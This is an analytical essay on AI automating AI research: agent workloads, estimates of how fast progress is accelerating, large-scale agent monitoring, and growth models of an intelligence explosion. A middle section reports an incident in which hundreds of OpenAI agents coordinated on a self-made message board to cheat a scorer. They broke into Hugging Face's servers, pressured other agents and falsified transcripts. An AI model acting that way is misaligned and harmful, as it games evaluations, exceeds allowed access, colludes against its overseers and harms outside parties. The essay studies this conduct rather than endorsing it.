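Until June, the agents' total running time was below the total working time of OpenAI's research staff. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. That ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* therefore warns against adding the human day and concluding that OpenAI has an effective workforce about four times the size of its research staff. Some agents duplicate each other's work or fail, so counting hours overstates their contribution. Others work much faster than a person, so counting hours understates theirs. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much useful research an agent does per hour, which is needed to convert hours into an effective workforce.

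OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of activity. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. This share probably understates the agents' part in planning, because OpenAI counted tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and a decision to abandon a project takes only one sentence. Still, OpenAI states that people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

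Several teams at OpenAI had held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal technical support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel where people answer them. This evidence is modest but hard to inflate, because it doesn't depend on a model's rating or on people's opinions of their own productivity.

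Agents at OpenAI often get human help on longer tasks. The company used an AI classifier to review the tasks researchers gave to agents, estimate how long each would take a person, and check whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore completed under half of these successful tasks alone, and their unaided share of all tasks of that length must be lower, because they failed at some. If they succeeded at 70%, for example, they would have finished fewer than 35% unaided.

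This contrasts sharply with time horizons of 16 hours or more on METR's tasks, where nobody helps the agent. A researcher's request is often much vaguer than those tasks and harder to check. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, for example when a researcher changed her mind halfway or got impatient. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which probably include much of the open-ended work.

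### Whether progress has sped up

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from staff surveys, as METR had found in its own earlier research. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

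In September Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanies the model's release. The card reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress, but it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

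METR's investigation then produced a higher estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed staff and had access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded in its 5 November report that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

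The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had finished training but not released. Mowshowitz adds that one can still argue from the public models alone that the index jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at an unchanged rate.

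METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Applying the same 80% to METR's full range gives 1.2 to 2.6 times. A doubling due to AI is well inside that range but a little above its center, so the estimates of the effect in the September card and the November report are closer than the headlines would lead readers to think.

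They do differ in what they imply about risk. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, compared the new findings with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's essay includes her comment and an earlier forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

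METR's conclusion is the best evidence on pace so far, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily. METR noted that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, which would soon make the estimate too low.

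An index can also rise faster for reasons that have little to do with AI labor. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer). On three of four measures, the best fit was one straight line for older models and a separate line, about two to three times as steep, for reasoning models; the fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers changed several things in the same few months, including how they trained models and how much computing power the models used to answer. Those changes fall inside METR's baseline period, so they can't by themselves explain what happened after October 2025, but another change of method could have had a similar effect.

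Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. METR is independent and had real access, so the closeness of its figure to Anthropic's is some evidence, though readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

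### How a large share of work can give a small speed-up

Staff at Anthropic told METR in October that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. AI now collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, yet the models improve only about twice as fast. METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. But overconfidence explains only part of the gap between the reported productivity and the pace of model improvement.

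Amdahl's law accounts for some of the gap, although here AI speeds up different parts of the job by different amounts. Suppose that Anthropic's shares describe how long the work would have taken without AI. About 10% goes on as before, 64% is work in which Claude collaborates and which goes *c* times faster, and 26% is work that Claude leads and which goes *l* times faster. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

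1 / (0.10 + 0.64/*c* + 0.26/*l*)

| Work in which Claude collaborates | Work that Claude leads | Research as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | Instant | 1.35 times faster |
| 1.2 times faster | 10 times faster | 1.5 times faster |
| 1.5 times faster | 10 times faster | 1.8 times faster |
| 1.5 times faster | Instant | 1.9 times faster |
| 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 2.9 times faster |

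The assumed speed-ups are invented, but the table shows that the result depends mostly on the large middle category, where people and AI work together. The headline figure of 26% has little effect. Once the work Claude leads is ten times faster, making it instant adds almost nothing.

The dates support the same conclusion. Anthropic's index of capabilities had been rising faster since October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, so work it led can't have caused the speedup in those first months. Staff told METR that AI still contributes to research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. A new model also depends on months of earlier research, so the 26% of work that Claude led in August may mostly affect later models.

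The formula assumes that AI takes over work people would otherwise have done, but much of the AI's work may be extra. Suppose a team does 100 units of work, then gives its agents 35 more that nobody would have bothered with before, such as more variants of an experiment or nicer charts. The agents now lead 35 of 135 units, or 26%, without having replaced any human work. If the extra units were worth doing, progress speeds up a little. This is the main reason to be careful with any figure for AI's share of work, code or running time, since people use cheap labor on less valuable things.

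Finished work also needs human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. A reviewer who could comfortably read everything five colleagues wrote can't read eight times as much, so either the code waits or the reviewer reads less carefully. Agents can review code too, but the bottleneck then moves to whichever decisions the company still wants a person to make.

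Computing power is another constraint. OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. That fits the growing use of agents, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew a lot over the same period. It expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. METR, by contrast, saw no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the question changed several times during the investigation. Whether the acceleration can reinforce itself depends on how these limits change as AI labor grows, which growth models examine.

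### More agents than people can watch

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent can carry it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system later checks transcripts (records of what agents wrote and did) and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

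Business Today reports that one to two transcripts per thousand are flagged. Combined with the weekly number of flagged transcripts, that implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people look at perhaps one in a million. Anthropic can report how often its monitors flag a transcript, but it has no comparable count of what they miss. This is new even if no single agent is better than a capable researcher, because nobody can notice unaided that two of thirty thousand agents have started their own project, as a manager could with thirty human researchers.

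### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents started a project of their own that ended in an attack on another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and had access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

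On 8 July OpenAI began experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that the investigators call highly persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. While looking, some came across traces of other agents, and one of them set up a message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages.

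By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. At first they mostly asked each other questions. Soon dozens or hundreds of them were working on joint projects, nearly all of which aimed to fool the program that would score their tasks. Some of the agents then decided they could learn how the scorer worked from data held by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and tried to break in. After one agent found a way to gain some access on 11 July, hundreds stopped their own work to help. In all, about 700 agents took part in the attack, which got into Hugging Face's servers.

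Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, but they organised themselves, and one became a leading coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and recipients often passed parts of their assignments on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming ownership of a shared resource, asking others to wait, and vetoing a step. These conventions did not always work, and some of the collaboration broke down into conflict.

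To learn how the evaluation behaved, some agents volunteered to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of completing their tasks. The coordinator also assigned certain agents to recruit others that had little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

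The OpenAI agents coordinated better than one would have expected from the team experiments of 2025. They divided the work among themselves, whereas in Anthropic's demonstration with 1,000 subagents one main agent handed it out. The OpenAI agents also ran on more than one model, so the division of labor did not depend on every agent being a copy of the same model. The result doesn't measure efficiency, because nobody ran the same number of agents without a board or counted how much of the effort behind the 70,000 messages was wasted.

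Much of the agents' effort was wasted. According to Greenblatt's short summary of the investigation (2026), they had found a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to disguise it because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. Hundreds of agents divided up tasks, built shared tools and attacked a company to get around an obstacle that did not exist. Single agents showed the same weakness in the shadow evaluations, where they worked for days from a mistaken early conclusion, and using many agents did not correct it here. Such poor judgement makes agents worse researchers but does not make them safer to run.

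### Why so many agents joined

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part because they expected the research on cheating to benefit many of them, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The LessWrong edition of the investigation describes one agent that worked out what was going on, called it malicious and refused to participate.

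The 90% rate describes agents that shared a problem and found each other, so we can't infer from it how a randomly chosen agent would have responded to the same invitation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were at most a few percent of the total, and most of them had already looked for a way to cheat.

The investigators found that the agents shared an immediate interest in passing an evaluation, but found no shared long-term aim. Whenever the investigators saw agents discuss falsifying transcripts, the purpose was to trick the automated scorer rather than people. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for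 that. The evidence fits this explanation well, except perhaps for the agents that gave up their own task for the group. Cotra still calls the incident a major warning shot, and thinks it may be the last one. Her view is compatible with the commenter's, because agents can coordinate against the people running them without wanting to take over.

At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. This is a problem beyond this one case because monitoring depends on transcripts, and measurements such as OpenAI's success rates do too, to some extent. Much of the investigation also depended on them. If agents learn to alter transcripts reliably, all of these become less trustworthy.

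### How the incident ended, and what remains unknown

The attack on Hugging Face faded before OpenAI shut anything down. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including every central coordinator that the investigators identified, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Activity on the board fell steeply by the end of 13 July. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that its training agents ran on. It brought the service back with many more restrictions. People did find and contain the agents, but the attack had already stopped growing for reasons unrelated to oversight.

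On 7 August OpenAI confined work involving GPT-6 Astra, its newest and most capable model, to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. Because those other models already had much more compute, the increase made up for about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI's researchers mostly put the chips to other uses, so limiting one model slowed work on that model but had little effect on the total compute used.

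Wijk and colleagues examined only 7 to 13 July in depth. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One commenter on LessWrong objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

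The cause of the misbehavior is the largest unknown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* sets out what METR wants a full investigation to establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions. METR expects this could take weeks or months. How far the case generalises depends heavily on the cause. If impossible tasks and weak isolation were enough to produce the misbehavior, OpenAI can fix both. But if training taught the agents to cheat and to help each other cheat, repairing the test environment would leave the same inclination in every copy of the model, including those doing ordinary research.

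## Calculations and growth models: how many AI researchers, and for how long

Company records only describe the current AI workforce, so forecasters have to calculate how large it could become once one instance matches one researcher, and how long AI would stay near that level. The estimated workforce is large under almost any assumptions. Estimates of the duration depend on a few quantities that nobody has measured well, and plausible values give anything from months to centuries.

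### From chips to researchers

An early estimate, which Holden Karnofsky published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, relies on the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy. Karnofsky borrowed his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and imagined a model, finished around 2036, that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can do remotely. He assumed that training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the machines that trained the model could run some 300 million copies for a year each. He took this as a reason to think that AIs of merely human ability could overpower humanity.

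A commenter objected that a developer that spends 99% of its budget on training can't afford to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that a developer that had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project worked.

Epoch AI estimated that in October 2025 OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so those chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by an assumed 4,000 tokens each, added a quarter for other customers, and got 20 trillion. Its final median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

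Epoch AI converted tokens into digital workers by estimating in two ways how many tokens equal a day of human work. The first estimate used a human thinking speed of about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. The second used the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers are equivalent to people only on tasks that GPT-5 could do.

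Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the same method to research. The paper has more than twenty authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It puts OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day. In RE-Bench runs of up to eight hours, models wrote about 5×10^5 tokens on average, which the paper treats as one researcher-day:

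10^13 ÷ (5×10^5) = 2×10^7

That is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. If the estimate of tokens per researcher-day is off by up to a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

Karnofsky's figure is higher mainly because he assumed much more computing power. If each copy needs 10^14 operations per second, as he assumed, OpenAI's 2025 chips could run about 1.2 million copies continuously. The training run he expected for 2036, spread over a year, would need almost 300 times as much computing power as those chips provide.

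### What a day of AI research would cost

Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models, but there is good reason to doubt this. The RE-Bench runs used 2024 models, which scored slightly below human experts at eight hours, so 5×10^5 tokens produced slightly less than a researcher-day of work even on tasks that a program can score. Developers have since turned to reasoning models. If developers reach expert quality by having each instance think for much longer, or many instances check each other, the first AI that matches a researcher could be expensive to run.

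The shadow evaluations allow a rough check against 2026 costs. Claude Opus 4.8 spent less than $1,500 over six days on each research project, which is under $83 per eight hours. GPT-5.6 Sol spent $3,000 in just over two days, or nearly $500 per eight hours. At the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, $10 per million tokens, these eight-hour amounts would have bought about 8 million and 50 million tokens.

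| Basis for one researcher-day | GPT-5 tokens, or their equivalent in cost | Researchers from 10^13 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 42 million |
| RE-Bench runs of up to eight hours | 500,000 | 20 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 1.3 to 13 million |
| Opus 4.8 on a shadow evaluation | At most 8 million | At least 1.2 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on a shadow evaluation | About 50 million | About 200,000 |

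On this evidence, the central figure of 20 million looks too high, perhaps by a factor of 10 to 100. Even the figure in the lowest row may be too high, given how poor these agents' papers were. But instances would still outnumber the staff even if the central figure were far too high. 10^13 tokens would support only 2,000 researchers if each used 5 billion tokens a day, which would cost $50,000 at the same price.

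The estimates also assume that a developer gives all of its inference compute to research, which for OpenAI would mean shutting down ChatGPT. Giving research a tenth would divide every number in the table by ten. But the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper also quotes OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

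Prices have fallen even faster. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance on a benchmark drops by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Better hardware explains part of that, and benchmarks differ from research work. But if the price of AI research fell at even the slowest of these rates, an AI researcher that cost $5,000 a day when it first appeared would cost about $560 a year later and $60 the year after. This suggests that the high cost of reasoning models would mainly delay large numbers of AI researchers, with a few expensive instances at first and many more within a year or two.

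### The growth equation

A larger research workforce can find ways to run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can then find further ways. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

*dA*/*dt* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

*A* is software quality and *E* is effective research labor. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. It would be 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubled the progress, but duplicated work pushes it lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

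Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

*g* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed staff, each doubling of *A* divides its growth rate by 2^β. Human research avoids this slowdown only by hiring, and in many sciences the number of researchers has had to grow steadily to keep progress constant.

Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows with the software. If *A* measures how efficiently the software uses chips, then doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. If *A* measures how efficiently developers train models, doubling it gives them better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the improvement is worth a doubling in number, which they admit is questionable. Putting *E* = *kA* into the growth rate gives

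*g* = *k*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β, the *returns to research effort*, is above 1. The growth rate falls if *r* is below 1 and stays constant if *r* is exactly 1.

To see how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A* has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, and add up nine doublings:

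4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, research that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The 17-month figure is less reliable than it looks. If the same series continued forever, it would add up to only 19 months, so the model reaches tenfold acceleration about two months before it predicts infinite progress. Real research must depart from the model at some point, and the 17-month figure comes from very near the part that can't be right.

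The result also depends on the two exponents separately, although most discussion focuses on their ratio, *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Halving both exponents leaves *r* at 1.39 but makes the tenfold acceleration take about 32 months.

### How well anyone knows r

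The estimates of *r* come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI. They measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and output by using earlier estimates of how much less computation a given result needs each year. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1, where progress would fade.

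Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that language models borrow ideas from other fields, so measuring research effort by papers on language misses some of it. They have only one average growth rate of output for each field, so they have to assume that software improved at a constant rate. They also call a λ above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either exponent alone.

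They also tried a method that doesn't use papers. If software quality grows at a steady rate, *r* equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of inputs. For OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, they estimate continuous growth rates of 1.3 a year for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, inputs grew at about 1.15 a year, so *r* is 0.96, just below the threshold.

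Correcting the errors could move *r* either way. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise *r*. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, as Chan and colleagues point out. On the other hand, some past software gains may have depended on the many more chips companies were buying at the time. The transformer, for example, helps a lot in large training runs but little in small ones. If the gains did depend on more chips, *r* would be lower without them than past data suggest.

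### Experiments need chips

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers doesn't supply more of it. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, between labor and compute. If σ is above 1, enough careful thinking can replace many experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, no matter how many AI instances are running.

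In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As salaries rose relative to the price of compute, the companies bought far more compute per employee. σ is larger when the mix of inputs responds more strongly to relative prices, and they estimated it at 2.58. At that value, an explosion driven by software alone is possible if *r* is high enough.

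Whitfill and Wu then considered that useful experiments may have to grow along with frontier models, since a trick that works on a small model can fail on a large one. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor without extra experiments is useless. If σ is zero, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could cause one, which they find fairly implausible.

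We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. There are 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the estimates, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if the true ratio changed over the decade, it could badly distort the results for the version with frontier experiments.

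Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case in which σ is exactly 1 and compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. With the chip supply fixed, their estimates of *r* shrink by a factor of three, which lowers the central values to between 0.4 and 0.63. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1. The 17-month calculation omits this correction because Chan and colleagues set compute limits aside for simplicity.

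The main reply is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. Developers already predict how a large model will perform from runs a fraction of its size. If results carried over from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many experiments. A one-time gain like this would raise the limit without removing it, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small runs. More efficient software doesn't help in the strict case, because it reduces the compute needed for frontier models and for experiments in the same proportion.

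A developer can also buy more chips as its AI earns more money. That weakens the limit, but progress then depends on how fast people build chip factories and power stations.

### Work that doesn't divide

The growth equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If a company replaced its thousand researchers with a million of equal quality, a λ of 1.40 would immediately make research 16,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues avoid this absurd result by starting from today's pace, which leaves the initial jump out of their calculation. Ho and Whitfill also point out that even unlimited copies of Alec Radford, who led early work on OpenAI's GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

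The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current state of the software limits how much progress research can produce. As a simple illustration, suppose progress is proportional to *AR*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the level of the software and *R* is research effort. This equals 0.9*A* when *R* is nine times *A*, and 0.99*A* when *R* is 99 times *A*, so eleven times as much research raises progress by only a tenth. The ceiling, *A*, rises as the software improves, so progress can continue, but even a huge workforce can't exceed the ceiling at any given time. Ho and Whitfill say that this version is harder to estimate from data, so nobody knows where the ceiling is.

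Extra copies of an AI researcher are least useful when each step of the work depends on the one before. Extra speed is worth more in such work, and a larger human staff would lack it. An instance that thinks ten times faster gets through dependent steps up to ten times faster, at least until it has to wait for an experiment.

### Tasks left to people

Amdahl's law also limits the speedup. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. If AI's part takes any time, a tenfold speedup requires AI to do more than 90% of the work, measured by how long people would have needed for it.

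The tenfold limit already assumes that the company moves all its researchers to the tasks that AI can't do, so people who used to spend a tenth of their time on those tasks now spend all of it there. If those tasks suit only a few senior researchers, the rest of the staff can't help much and the limit is lower.

A more promising reply is that the human share doesn't stay at a tenth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, so doing one very well can't make up for a lack of progress on another. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology raises the amount of AI research from each unit of compute by η%, which adds labor to tasks that AI can already do. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%, which raises the limit on total research output.

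With μ near 1, for example, each doubling of technology would halve the human share, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, and so double the limit on the speed-up, from 10 to 20 and then to 40. With μ near zero, the workforce could grow a thousandfold without changing the limit, much as more agents like those in the shadow evaluations would add engineering but not better research directions.

Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. They concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

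### Waiting for training runs

A frontier training run can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that this delay matters more than it does in most growth models. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each discovery immediately made every AI researcher better, but many gains arrive only with a new AI model. *Generation time* is Ord's term for how long one trip around the loop takes.

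He proves that progress made in separate steps can become infinite within a finite time only if the steps shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. In an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in half a year, and so on, completing infinitely many doublings in four years. But if every step takes at least some minimum time, progress never becomes infinite, however large each improvement is.

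This creates a problem for the 17-month calculation. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, but the third takes 2.6 months and the ninth about half a month. By then a three-month training run lasts as long as nearly six doublings, so progress would fall behind the formula unless each new model were more than fifty times better than the one before.

Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an already trained model with further training or better scaffolds, which takes days or less, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the main run. Ord expects the shortest loops to stop producing gains quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Rewriting a scaffold repeatedly will help for a while but won't make a weak model strong. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either workaround can help.

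Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would first grow exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the research loop, then settle into much faster exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. He does not find this reassuring, since research that ran just ten times faster would pack a decade of progress into each year.

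### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

These models mostly begin at full automation, but the intermediate regime starts earlier, while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves itself strongly enough to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the answer is yes if the product is above 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from better software)

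They set the return to research at 1, because both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last factor at 6.5. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

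The observed gain seems lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, although the gain per point appears to be rising.

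By the same arithmetic, meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have required nearly a twelvefold gain. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported to METR in October doesn't show that the loop has closed. It is weak evidence, and it came from a newer model that presumably scores more than 16 points above Sonnet. Research effort also depends on experiments, so it rises by less than an engineer's own gain in speed.

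The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If software improves tenfold a year while inputs triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, below the observed 9%. The negative conclusion therefore depends on choosing an estimate of software progress near the low end. It also depends on the staff survey, which probably overstates the benefit of AI and so biases the result toward a positive conclusion.

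Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration either. If a program already uses chips at 50% of their capacity, AI can at most double its speed. AI may also speed up only the parts of training that are easy to test, and the other parts would soon take up most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. They also think AI could improve rapidly at optimising software while becoming useful in the wider economy much more slowly. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the pattern may later change.

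### How long the regime would last

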